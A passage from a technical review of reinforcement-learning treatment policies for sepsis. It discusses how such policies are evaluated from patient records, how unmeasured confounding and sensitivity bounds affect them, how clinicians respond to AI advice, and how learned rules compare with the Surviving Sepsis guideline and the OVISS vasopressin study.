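For the first kind of case, they picked a state in which most readings were normal and the white blood cell count was slightly raised. Clinicians most often gave 30 mL of fluid, probably just enough to keep the IV line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and norepinephrine at 0.13 µg/kg/min. Clinicians had done this in 6 of the 632 windows in that state.

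One patient in this state was a woman recovering from heart bypass surgery who had shown signs of fluid in the lungs. Her doctors were removing fluid with diuretics, drugs that increase urine output, and she later went home in good condition. Twenty hours into her stay, the policy would have restarted both treatments at higher doses, which would probably have put more fluid into her lungs. In two of five simulated courses, she left intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors. Her simulated blood pressure also barely changed after the drug, although a real patient responds within half an hour.

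The second patient had collapsed because of a large lung tumour and later died. The model predicted survival in all five simulated courses, with modest doses of fluid and vasopressors. Neither would have treated the cancer, and the model's state had no variable for it.

The team had chosen these two patients because their cases looked suspicious, so the cases do not show how often the model fails. Ji and colleagues therefore looked for the same problems across the whole dataset.

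They found that the policy often recommended rare treatments because of small samples. In the state described above, all six patients who received the recommended treatment survived. Of the 161 who received the common treatment, 148 (92%) survived. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients would survive about 60% of the time, so the record is no evidence for the aggressive dose. The original team had excluded only transitions seen fewer than five times, so these six cases were kept.

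Ji and colleagues then examined the 100 states in which clinicians had chosen the recommended action least often. On average, the recommended action was recorded about six times per state, compared with 154 times for the most common action. The most common action included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended one in 87. The 100 states account for 26% of all recorded transitions.

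The model also predicted that patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors. A large dose here means one in the upper half of all non-zero doses.

| Stays that ended in survival | Ended on a vasopressor | Ended on a large dose |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded stays | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Recorded stays cut off at the time limit | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Simulated stays under the policy | 52.8% | 31.2% |

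The 20-window time limit is part of the cause. When a recorded stay ran longer, the data preparation added a final step straight to survival or death. The model treats that step as the patient leaving intensive care. Because the model does not track how long a patient has been there, it also predicts these false exits in earlier windows.

For example, if every patient stayed exactly 20 windows and the model had only one state, it would estimate a 5% chance of leaving in each window. Its simulated stays would also last 20 windows on average, but 62% would end before the 20th. In their reply, the original team had cited a close match in average length as evidence that the model fitted the data. Ji and colleagues found that the spread of lengths did not match, even when the simulated patients received the clinicians' own treatment.

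A clinician could have objected to the 848 mL recommendation after reading only a decision tree. The tree would not have shown the early exits, because they are part of the model that produced the doses.

### Recorded decisions that most change the estimate

A value estimate can also depend heavily on a few unusual records. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, developed a way to find them. A transition is one recorded step, which consists of a state, a treatment, a reward and the next state. Its influence is the change in the policy's estimated value when researchers remove it from the data:

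influence of step j = |estimate without step j − full estimate| / |full estimate|

The main version of their method uses fitted Q-evaluation and estimates each Q-value by averaging similar past cases. Suppose four past cases match the policy's treatment in some state, with values of 60, 64, 56 and −80. The average is 25, but it would be 60 without the last case. If many patients pass through this state, that one case can change the estimate for the whole policy. With 400 matching cases, it would hardly change the average.

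Gottesman and colleagues flag every step with an influence above 5%. If no step is flagged, the estimate is at least stable. A clinician judges whether each flagged step shows a typical response to treatment, unless the step leads to a state where no similar patient received the policy's next treatment. In that case, the records cannot support an estimate.

The method was tested on 6,863 steps from 346 MIMIC-III patients with acute low blood pressure. The policy gave each patient the most common treatment among the 50 most similar states. An intensive-care doctor reviewed the six steps that had an influence above 5%.

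In one step, the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped and nobody treated it, but the readings before and after were normal. This step alone had an influence of 29%. The doctor judged the low reading to be a measurement error or a brief, harmless dip. When the team replaced it with the previous normal value of 80 mm Hg, the step was no longer influential. In another step, the patient became less conscious and their blood pressure fell, but the record showed treatment only in the next window. The doctor attributed this to a wrong time stamp, and moving two fluid doses one window earlier removed the flag.

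The first correction is easy to accept, but the second is riskier because staff sometimes treat patients late, and moving the doses would then erase a real delay. Researchers should check such changes against the notes where they can.

The method also considers one step at a time. If two similar patients have the same recording error, removing either one may change the estimate little because the other still supports it. An estimate with no influential steps can also be wrong for every patient in the same way, for example if sicker patients consistently received more treatment. Gottesman and colleagues warn that the check is not exhaustive.

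### Comparing policies on prototype patients

Clinicians can review a dozen representative recommendations, but not thousands. In *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning*, Matsson and Johansson train a model to choose a small set of past cases, called prototypes, from the records. Matsson says prototypes are meant to show the situations in which a proposed policy differs from current practice. The model compares a patient with the prototypes to estimate how likely clinicians were to give each treatment. Importance sampling then uses those probabilities as usual, and researchers can break the policy's estimated value down by prototype.

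In this invented example, estimated patient survival is three percentage points higher under the policy than under the clinicians' treatment, and the table shows where the gain comes from.

| Prototype | Share of similar patients | Clinicians usually give | Policy gives | Estimated gain in group (points) | Share of total gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure, low lactate | 70% | No drugs | No drugs | 0 | 0 |
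| Pressure 60 mm Hg, lactate 3 mmol/L | 25% | 1,000 mL fluid | Low-dose norepinephrine | +4 | +1 |
| Pressure 48 mm Hg, lactate 9 mmol/L | 5% | High-dose norepinephrine | No drugs | +40 | +2 |

Two-thirds of the gain comes from 5% of the patients and depends on withholding norepinephrine in profound shock, which clinicians would not find credible. The gain in the second row is plausible, so researchers could study that change separately.

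On sepsis records, the prototype model was about as accurate as the usual models of clinicians' behaviour. The main risk is that a few prototypes cannot represent every patient. A patient with heart failure may be closest to a prototype with a healthy heart, and a clinician who approves the recommendation for the prototype has not approved it for that patient. Matsson and Johansson used a simulator to study the bias caused by restricting the model to prototypes.

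### Finding the patients a policy would help or harm

A policy with a good average can still harm some groups. Keramati, Gottesman and colleagues (2022), in *Identification of Subgroups With Similar Benefits in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, grow a tree that divides patients by how much they would gain or lose under a new policy, based on their condition at the start of the stay. The tree resembles a causal tree, but it compares whole policies instead of single treatments. For a group of n patients, the estimated effect is:

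T = (1/n) × Σ (wᵢgᵢ − gᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the patient's discounted return and wᵢ is the importance-sampling weight. The first term estimates the new policy's value, and the second gives the clinicians' result.

Small groups often seem to have large effects by chance, so the algorithm needs to know how uncertain each estimate is. With few patients, the usual estimate of the variance is itself unreliable. Keramati and colleagues use a cautious upper limit instead, which depends on the effective sample size (ESS) and the largest possible return:

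variance ≤ (largest return)² × (1/ESS − 1/n)

The algorithm splits a group if doing so lowers the loss, which is roughly twice this limit minus the squared effect, averaged over patients. In an invented example, 1,000 patients have an ESS of 100, an average effect of +0.05 and a largest return of 1. The limit is 0.009, and the loss is 0.0155. Splitting them into two groups of 500, each with an ESS of 50, doubles the limit to 0.018. If the groups have effects of +0.15 and −0.05, the loss rises to 0.0235, so the algorithm doesn't split them. If the effects are +0.30 and −0.20, the loss falls to −0.029, so it does. The full method also penalises groups whose effect may be smaller than a threshold that clinicians choose.

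Keramati and colleagues tested the method on a sepsis simulator in which the new policy was better on average but worse for patients with diabetes. With 50,000 simulated patients, the method identified those with diabetes as a group that would be worse off. For stays of up to 13 steps, the full method, with its cautious limit, split patients into four groups on average, compared with 26 for a version that used the usual variance estimate. Errors grew with longer stays, as they do with most estimates that multiply weights over time.

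They then applied the method to 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III and discussed the results with an intensive-care doctor. The tree, which had to keep at least 1,000 patients in each group, divided them into five groups. The new policy imitated the treatment of similar patients but judged similarity on only 12 measurements. Its estimated value was 65.33, with an effective sample size of 146.8.

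The paper describes this as a gain of 2.43 in "survival chance". If the reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, as in the AI Clinician, 18.4% mortality gives the clinicians a value of about 63. The gain would then be 2.43 points of value, or about 1.2 percentage points of survival. With 146.8 equally weighted patients, the margin of error on survival is about six percentage points, and the five groups average only about 29 patients each. The groups give clinicians reasonable questions to look into, but the estimates behind them are weak.

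### What doctors did with the information

Inspection by researchers does not show how a doctor would use a recommendation at the bedside. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes an early attempt to bring the AI Clinician closer to practice. The designers trained the model on 18,143 patients and built the AI Clinician Explorer, an interactive display of each patient's course.

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied a wider range of AI information. They followed six intensive-care teams on morning rounds in four hospitals, then asked 25 doctors in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four complex sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV. Each doctor worked on one case without AI and three with different AI displays. The displays showed a recommended treatment, a risk score, unusual features of the case or what other clinicians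 had done. All the displayed information came from the 100 most similar past cases, which a neural network selected.

The doctors rarely simply accepted or rejected the AI's information. Just mentioning an option could change their plans. One patient had a lot of excess fluid and worsening breathing, and every AI display for him mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine of them gave the drug. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered diuretics.

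Doctors also reconsidered their plan when they learned that few of their colleagues had chosen it, and Sivaraman and colleagues saw them reject it in four cases. All six doctors who saw a recommendation to stop a patient's second vasopressor accepted it, but most doctors who did not see the recommendation also thought the drug should be stopped.

The doctors often adapted the advice. When a display recommended adding a second vasopressor, several preferred to give fluid first and add the drug only if the patient did not respond. On rounds, one doctor described a patient's response to treatment as diagnostic information. A policy that names one dose for the next four hours does not allow this kind of trial, although a tree could include the response as a later question.

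The teams on rounds saw little use for AI in the first hours of sepsis, when guidelines and hospital rules largely determine treatment. They saw more use for it in decisions that vary between doctors, such as how much fluid to give and when to withdraw support. In complex cases, the 25 doctors preferred concrete figures about similar patients to a plain recommendation. The displays withheld figures for any treatment that fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received. This avoided showing unreliable figures, but it frustrated several doctors because the option they wanted to check was often missing.

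### Did explanations help doctors reject bad advice?

The evidence does not show that explanations reliably help doctors catch unsafe recommendations. Sivaraman and colleagues note that, across many studies, explanations have had mixed effects on how much people rely on AI. Their study included no deliberately unsafe recommendations, and its four cases had no agreed correct answers, so it could not measure how often doctors caught a dangerous one.

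For two patients, some displays suggested that giving neither fluids nor vasopressors led to the best outcomes. Many doctors disagreed. One suspected that liver disease was causing the patient's kidneys to fail, a possibility the display had not mentioned, and chose vasopressors because such patients need a higher blood pressure. These displays were probably misleading for the same reason that the no-drug policy scored highly.

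Other doctors also found this kind of figure persuasive. One chose diuretics after seeing that similar patients who received them had a lower risk of death. Clinicians tend to remove fluid from patients who are stable enough to tolerate it, so the lower risk may partly reflect which patients received diuretics. The doctor could see the figure, the number of similar patients and the treatment, but not why the earlier clinicians had chosen it.

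An explanation can also prompt doctors to investigate and then do the opposite of what it implies. The display of unusual features highlighted one patient's history of heart valve disease, which is a reason to limit fluids. Four of the five doctors who saw it investigated further, found that a recent heart scan showed no current disease, and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave this patient more than a litre.

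Some doctors who saw a surprising recommendation thought of a medical reason for it and then followed it. This may be good reasoning if the recommendation is right, but an experienced doctor can find a plausible reason for many wrong doses too. A doctor who sees a threshold of 62 mm Hg in a readable tree may likewise think of a justification that played no part in how the algorithm chose it, and so feel more confident in the rule.

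## Why a readable policy can stay unproven: reasons for treatment that were not recorded

Clinicians often choose a treatment for reasons they don't record. If those reasons also affect survival, a policy learned from the records can recommend the worse treatment. Writing the policy as a readable tree does not correct this.

### What has to be true of the records

The conditions Wang and Tom list for treatment regimes apply to every method of estimating a policy's value from past patients, and only some of them can be tested with data.

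| Condition | Meaning | Can data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Patients who happened to get the policy's treatment had the outcome the policy would have given them | Mostly not |
| No unmeasured confounding at any step | Among patients with the same recorded history, nothing unrecorded influenced both the clinician's choice and the outcome | No |
| Overlap | Clinicians sometimes gave the recommended treatment to each kind of patient | Yes, for recorded variables |

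Consistency fails if one patient's treatment affects another. In their work on truncation by death, Park and colleagues expect no such effect, because one patient's sepsis is unlikely to change the severity of another's. But a nurse busy with one patient could start another's infusion late. Consistency also fails if a recommendation covers several treatments. The AI Clinician's highest vasopressor level includes every dose above 0.45 µg/kg/min, so the recorded outcomes come from a mixture of doses, but a patient treated under the policy would receive only one.

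The second condition has to hold in every time window. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) argue in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that it almost never does when researchers do not know how the original decisions were made. Clinicians act on what they see and what patients tell them, and they record little of it. A patient may also have an undiagnosed illness such as heart failure, which can delay the recognition of sepsis and the first antibiotics. Since no statistical test can rule out a missing confounder, Gottesman and colleagues leave it to people who know the disease to judge whether one is missing.

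Researchers can check overlap by counting treatments in each leaf, but only for patients who look alike in the records. In the example below, clinicians treated exactly half of the patients in a leaf, so the overlap appears ideal.

### A leaf that gives the wrong advice

In this invented example, a leaf of the tree holds 2,000 patients with similar recorded measurements. Half of them look gravely ill to the clinician at the bedside, but nobody records this. Vasopressors cut deaths from 50% to 40% among the gravely ill and from 15% to 10% among the rest. Clinicians give vasopressors to 90% of the gravely ill and 10% of the rest.

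| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look gravely ill | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Others | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 135 (15%) |
| All, as the records show them | 1,000 | 370 (37%) | 1,000 | 185 (18.5%) |

If everyone were treated, 25% of patients would die, compared with 32.5% if nobody were treated. The records contain only the last row, where treated patients died twice as often as untreated ones. A tree fitted to these outcomes would produce a policy of withholding the drug.

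The usual checks would not reveal the mistake. Under a policy of withholding treatment, each untreated patient has a weight of 2, and the effective sample size is 1,000, far larger than in most sepsis studies. The estimated mortality is 18.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 21%, but the true figure is 32.5%. With a hundred times as many patients, the interval would narrow to 18.3% to 18.7%. Fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimates would also give 18.5%, because they use the same records.

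### Two worlds with the same records

The records would look the same if the drug were harmful. World A in the next table is the case described above. In world B, the patients in the leaf are all equally ill, clinicians treat a random half of them, and the drug doubles the risk of death.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| How clinicians choose | They treat 90% of the gravely ill and 10% of the others | They treat half, at random |
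| Recorded deaths with the drug | 370 of 1,000 | 370 of 1,000 |
| Recorded deaths without it | 185 of 1,000 | 185 of 1,000 |
| Deaths if everyone were treated | 25% | 37% |
| Deaths if nobody were treated | 32.5% | 18.5% |
| Better policy | Treat | Withhold |

Any calculation that uses only these records must give the same answer in both worlds, so its advice is wrong in one of them. More patients would bring the recorded percentages closer to 37% and 18.5% in both worlds. At most, a different algorithm might write the same rule more clearly.

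Any set of patient records could have come from clinicians who had no unrecorded reasons for their treatment choices. The recorded differences in outcome would then be the true effects of treatment. Because this is possible for every dataset, a model that fits the records well is not evidence that unrecorded reasons were absent.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment can also make a treatment look better than it is. If undiagnosed heart failure delays antibiotics and raises the risk of death, patients who got antibiotics early will have done better partly because fewer of them had heart failure.

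### Signs of the problem in sepsis records

Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had no comparable untreated patients, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, for which it had almost no data, over aggressive treatment, which had poor recorded outcomes.

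Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, traced this bias against treatment to the way researchers define states. They divided 21,189 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III into 4-hour windows and used 200 clusters and 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. When they clustered the measurements directly, patients in septic shock often shared a state with patients who were not. In the 15 states with the most shock, the two groups typically received very different vasopressor doses, so clinicians had evidently distinguished between patients whom the model treated as identical.

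To reduce the mixing of different kinds of patients within a state, Liu and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis before clustering. This method finds the weighted sums of the measurements most closely related to a chosen set of variables, here the dose given, death and the diagnosis of sepsis or shock. Clustering on the top five sums separated shock from other cases better, and patients within a state then received similar doses. They acknowledge that some mixing remained.

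The remedy can use only what is in the records, so no weighting of measurements would reveal the unrecorded sign in the invented leaf. The improvement is also partly built in, because the method was fitted to the doses that clinicians gave, and the definition of shock requires a vasopressor. Another drawback is that if clinicians treat everyone in a state alike, the state contains no differently treated patients for comparison.

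Even after the remedy, the algorithm rated 69.9% of clinicians' actions as worse than its own choice, with 99% confidence. It also recommended the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians gave them. Some of this disagreement could come from the original bias. The confidence level accounts only for chance variation, and Liu and colleagues say that their resampling cannot detect biases in the data.

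They add that clinicians who know more than the algorithm may get better results than its policy even when the clinicians' estimated value is lower. The estimate assumes that clinicians chose treatments at random in the recorded proportions. In the invented leaf, 28.75% of patients would die if a random half were treated. Under the clinicians, who gave the drug mostly to the patients it helped more, 27.75% died.

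### When doses seem to make no difference

Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, asked whether recorded doses help predict what happens to a patient next. If they do not, an algorithm can learn little from them. They trained 81 neural networks on hourly data from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and eICU to predict changes in three severity scores 6, 12 and 18 hours ahead. Some networks received both the patient's condition and the doses given in the following hours, some only the condition, and some only the doses.

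The networks given both kinds of information predicted about as well as those without the doses. In the trained networks, replacing the true doses with zeros or shuffling them between patients changed the typical error by at most 0.1 standard deviations for the SOFA score and 0.05 for the other two. Predictions became clearly worse only when the team entered the average dose for every patient, probably because patients rarely receive both drugs constantly.

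Clinicians varied their treatment in ways that were hard to predict. When Park, Sivaraman and Perer trained networks to predict the doses, the predictions were poor, especially for fluids. The doses therefore probably did not follow so closely from the patient's condition that they added nothing. The team suggests that the variation was too small to change outcomes measurably, perhaps because a range of doses works about equally well. They also consider that filling in missing data made patients look more alike, or that their networks failed to learn how to use the doses.

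Unmeasured confounding could produce the same result. Suppose clinicians in the invented leaf had treated 62% of the gravely ill patients and 38% of the others. Recorded mortality would be 28.6% with the drug and 28.3% without it. A network would learn that the drug makes almost no difference, although treating everyone would still prevent 7.5 deaths per 100 patients compared with treating no one. The study therefore cannot show whether doses matter little or whether they seem to matter little because sicker patients received larger ones.

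### How strong would the hidden reason have to be?

Sensitivity analysis starts from an assumed limit on how much hidden reasons influenced treatment, then calculates the best and worst values a policy could have within it. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, use a limit called Λ (lambda), which statisticians had developed for single decisions:

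1/Λ ≤ (odds of treatment given the record and the hidden factor) / (odds of treatment given the record alone) ≤ Λ

The odds of treatment are the chance of treatment divided by the chance of no treatment. In this leaf, the odds are 1 according to the records but 9 for patients who look gravely ill, so the true Λ is 9. If Λ is 1, there are no unrecorded reasons for treatment.

Suppose Λ is at most 2. Half of the patients in the leaf received the drug, so each patient, treated or untreated, represents two patients in the leaf on average. Under this limit, each could represent between 1.5 and 3. If the 370 treated patients who died each represent 1.5, deaths under universal treatment would be 555 of 2,000, or 27.75%. If the 185 untreated patients who died each represent 3, deaths without treatment would also be 555 of 2,000.

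| Limit on Λ | Possible deaths if everyone were treated | Possible deaths if nobody were treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| 1.5 | 30.8–46.3% | 15.4–23.1% |
| 2 | 27.8–52.8% | 13.9–27.8% |
| 9 | 20.6–65.0% | 10.3–54.7% |
| No limit | 18.5–68.5% | 9.3–59.3% |

The records support the advice to withhold the drug only if Λ is below 2. Above that, the ranges overlap, so the records can't be used to choose between giving and withholding it. Reporting this threshold would be more useful to clinicians than reporting the 18.5% alone, because they could judge whether unrecorded signs might double the odds of giving a vasopressor.

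Researchers have to assume the limit because they cannot test it with the records. Bruns-Smith and Zhou describe a common way to choose it by comparing the hidden factor with recorded ones. If leaving out lactate shifted the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 1.5, researchers might argue that nothing unrecorded matters more than twice as much, and set Λ at 3. This works best when the most important reasons for treatment were recorded, but a bedside impression may matter more than any single laboratory value.

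The bounds in the last row of the table assume nothing about hidden reasons for treatment, so they cannot show which treatment is better, but they can show that a claim is false. For example, a simulator that predicted 10% deaths if everyone in the leaf were treated would be wrong whatever the hidden reasons were, because patients who were treated and died already make up 18.5% of the leaf. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) derives bounds for sequences of decisions that hold under any amount of hidden confounding. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) uses bounds of this kind to test predictions from Pulse, an open-source simulator of human physiology, against the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III.

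### More decisions, wider bounds

Sepsis policies make many decisions per patient, and small hidden influences add up. Namkoong and colleagues measure these influences with Γ (gamma), the ratio of the odds of treatment for two patients who have the same recorded history but differ in the hidden factor. In the leaf above, the odds are 9 and 1/9, so Γ is 81.

They illustrate the problem with a treatment that has no effect. A hidden coin toss decides whether each patient has a good outcome. In each window, with a Γ of 2, clinicians treat 59% of the patients who will have a good outcome and 41% of the others. The next table gives the estimate that unlimited records would produce if a good outcome means survival.

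| Windows | Estimated survival, always treating | Estimated survival, never treating | True survival, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 41% | 50% |
| 6 | 89% | 11% | 50% |
| 18 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 50% |

Among patients who were always treated, the ratio of survivors to deaths is Γ raised to half the number of windows. This ratio grows exponentially, so by the 18th window a useless drug appears to save almost everyone. Bounds that place no limit on hidden reasons also widen quickly, because they depend on the share of patients whose whole treatment matched the policy. If half match in each of six windows, only 1.6% match in all of them, and the range of possible mortality is 98 percentage points wide.

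Namkoong and colleagues therefore also study an easier case, in which hidden reasons affect only one decision. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics for sepsis, after which the care team follows standard protocols. They tested this in a sepsis simulator that ran for at most five steps, comparing two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first step. Giving antibiotics was truly better, and a hidden factor linked to recovery influenced who received them, with Γ set to 5.

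A simple bound, which multiplies or divides every patient's weight by Γ, could confirm the benefit of antibiotics only up to a Γ of 1.75. Namkoong and colleagues' tighter bound confirmed it up to 5.6 because it requires the adjusted weights to average out across patients, so they cannot all be wrong in the same direction. This is useful for a policy with one doubtful decision, but a tree for fluids and vasopressors advises clinicians every four hours, and their impression of the patient could influence every decision. Namkoong and colleagues say that even two to five affected decisions would need a new method. Their bounds also reweight past patients, so the treatments those patients received must overlap with the ones the policy recommends, and this overlap became a problem beyond ten steps.

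Bruns-Smith and Zhou allow a hidden factor at every step but assume that it does not depend on earlier hidden factors or treatments. In a simple model with one measurement, the gap between the ordinary estimate and the worst case grows in proportion to the logarithm of Λ, so raising Λ from 2 to 4 only doubles it. The gap also grows with the number of steps, linearly if disturbances in the patient's condition fade, quadratically if they persist, and exponentially if they build up. A deteriorating patient in shock may be closest to the last case.

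The assumption of no memory fits a momentary impression better than undiagnosed heart failure, which lasts the whole stay. Researchers can partly check the assumption because it implies that the recorded conditions form a Markov process. Data can show that they don't, but cannot prove the assumption true.

Researchers can also search for the policy whose worst-case outcome is best. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this was done with MIMIC-III sepsis records, using a Λ between 1.4 and 2.5. Allowing for hidden confounding moved the recommendations away from fluids and towards vasopressors. So the original advice depended on assuming no hidden reasons for treatment, but the new advice depends on the chosen Λ. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) describes a related method tested on the same sepsis simulator,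 with the patient's diabetes hidden from the algorithm. The method estimates from the recorded vital signs how much diabetes could matter. In a simulator, researchers can then reveal the diabetes and check the estimate, which they cannot do with hospital records.

### Asking clinicians for the missing reason

A readable tree makes it easier for doctors to notice unrecorded reasons for treatment. Gottesman and colleagues recommend asking expert clinicians whether the algorithm's representation of the patient's state leaves out anything important. An intensive-care doctor who reads the invented leaf can see that it withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, although clinicians gave them to half of these patients. The doctor may then say, "I treat the ones whose skin is cold and mottled." Few doctors could identify that missing information by looking at state 412 of a table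 or the weights of a network.

Researchers can check whether another recorded variable predicts which patients in the same leaf were treated. If one does, the tree has left out information that clinicians used, as Liu and colleagues found with shock. If none does, the choice may have come from habit or from something unrecorded, and a clinician is the best person to ask.

Once a doctor names the reason, researchers can try to measure it. They might find mottled skin in the nursing notes, or ask staff to record it from now on. With perfect records of the sign, the leaf would split into two, and each half would show the true benefit of the drug. But if the notes were wrong for 5% of patients in each group, the estimated death rate after adjustment would be about 30% with the drug and 27% without it, so the tree would still advise withholding the drug. The doctor could also be mistaken about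 the reason, especially if other clinicians made the decisions more than ten years ago.

Outside evidence can help even when nobody can recover the sign. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes using a job-training study that assigned eligibility at random as a benchmark for choosing Λ. The same reasoning applies to the leaf, where the drug causes more deaths than it prevents in every possible world if Λ is below 2. If a randomised trial in similar patients found that the drug did no harm, Λ would have to be at least 2. Researchers would then know that hidden reasons had strongly influenced treatment in this leaf, and they should use a Λ at least that large when judging the tree's advice on the same drug in other leaves.

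## Learned rules against sepsis guidelines and randomised trials

Randomised trials assign treatments by chance, so clinicians' unrecorded reasons for choosing a treatment cannot distort the comparison. Sepsis guidelines draw on such trials where they exist, which makes the guidelines a useful standard for judging a learned rule. But trials have left many dosing questions unanswered, and on those the guidelines rely on little more than expert opinion.

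### What the 2026 guideline advises

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign is a joint project of American and European intensive-care societies. A 69-member panel wrote its current guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). A strong recommendation means nearly all patients in the situation should get the treatment. A conditional one means most should, but clinicians should weigh the individual case. The panel also grades how certain the evidence is. The table draws on the Society of Critical Care Medicine's published list, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*.

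| Advice for adults with septic shock | Strength | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 mL/kg of salt solution in the first 3 hours | Conditional | Low |
| After that, either generous or sparing fluids | Conditional | Low |
| Aim for a mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg, not higher | Strong | Moderate |
| From age 65, aim for 60–65 mm Hg | Conditional | Low |
| Norepinephrine before dopamine | Strong | High |
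| Norepinephrine before vasopressin | Conditional | Low |
| Add vasopressin if the norepinephrine dose keeps rising | Conditional | Moderate |
| Add epinephrine if pressure is still too low | Conditional | Very low |

The advice on adding vasopressin is based on nine trials with 1,439 patients. Vasopressin lowered the risk of death by 11%, but the confidence interval runs from a 21% reduction to a 1% increase. The panel does not specify a norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Panel members who use vasopressin start it at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 µg/kg/min, with an interquartile range of 0.2 to 0.5.

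Written as a tree, the advice looks roughly like this.

```
Has the patient received 30 mL/kg of fluid?
|
+-- No:  LEAF 1  give the rest within the first 3 hours
|                (in unstable shock, consider a vasopressor at the same time)
|
+-- Yes: Is mean arterial pressure below target?
      +-- No:  LEAF 2  adjust vasopressors to stay near the target
      +-- Yes: Is the patient on norepinephrine?
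            +-- No:  LEAF 3  start norepinephrine
            +-- Yes: Does the dose keep rising?
                  +-- No:  LEAF 4  adjust norepinephrine
                  +-- Yes: LEAF 5  add vasopressin, then epinephrine
```

The tree does not cover fluid given after the first 30 mL/kg. To guide decisions about further fluid, the panel suggests a leg-raise test or a small trial bolus rather than a physical examination alone.

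### Thresholds side by side

Most leaves of the guideline tree give a target, and clinicians adjust the drug until they reach it. Under SCCM's remarks, any mean arterial pressure within about 5 mm Hg of 65 is acceptable. Most learned policies instead specify a dose for the next one to four hours.

| Variable | Guideline | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid already given | 30 mL/kg | AI Clinician: overall fluid balance, with no threshold |
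| Mean arterial pressure | 65 mm Hg, or 60–65 from age 65 | Zhang, Zheng and Liu: the day-1 score favours fluid most at 62.1 mm Hg |
| Choice of vasopressor | Norepinephrine, then vasopressin, then epinephrine | AI Clinician: all drugs converted to one norepinephrine dose |
| Bedside signs | Leg-raise test, mottled skin, time for colour to return to a pressed fingertip | Usually absent |

Agreement with the guideline is weak evidence for a learned rule. Clinicians in the records may already have been following earlier guidelines, and researchers often keep the learned policy close to what clinicians did. A mean arterial pressure threshold near 65 mmHg can also come from misaligned time windows.

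A learned policy's departure from a guideline matters more when the evidence behind the guideline is stronger. For sepsis patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, the panel recommends breaths of about 6 mL/kg over breaths above 10 mL/kg and rates the evidence as high quality, so a ventilator policy that chose 11 mL/kg for them would almost certainly be wrong. A policy that gave 20 mL/kg of initial fluids would contradict only low-certainty advice and might be right.

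Trials can also make a policy's estimated benefit less believable. The AI Clinician had a large estimated benefit and recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Prescott and colleagues pooled four trials, with 3,320 patients, that compared sparing with generous fluids after the first dose. The estimated risk of death was the same in both groups, with a confidence interval from 9% lower to 10% higher. None of these trials tested the AI Clinician's doses. But if moving patients from fluids to vasopressors makes no difference on average, any benefit from the policy would have to come from choosing the right patients and times.

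### OVISS: a learned rule for starting vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to try to determine when to add vasopressin, a threshold the guideline does not give. The study, known as OVISS, trained a model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals who were already receiving norepinephrine. For each hour of a patient's stay, up to 120 hours, the model chose between starting vasopressin and waiting. The reward combined survival to hospital discharge with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose.

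The team then applied the rule to 628 other patients from the same hospitals and to 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, drawn from MIMIC-IV, eICU and a Pennsylvania hospital group. In the outside data, far more patients would have started vasopressin under the rule, and at lower doses of norepinephrine.

| At the start of vasopressin (medians) | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients started | 31% | 87% |
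| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's estimated reward under weighted importance sampling was 31 points higher than the clinicians' (interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 patients from the original hospitals, the estimated gain was 15 points (interval −48 to 129).

Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which clinicians acted as the rule advised with hours in which they did not, after weighting for recorded differences between patients. Their main result was that matching the rule went with lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). They give no absolute difference in mortality. About 41% of the outside patients died, and if the ratio applied to a whole stay, that would fall to about 36%, though this conversion is rough because the regression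 works hour by hour. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule chose.

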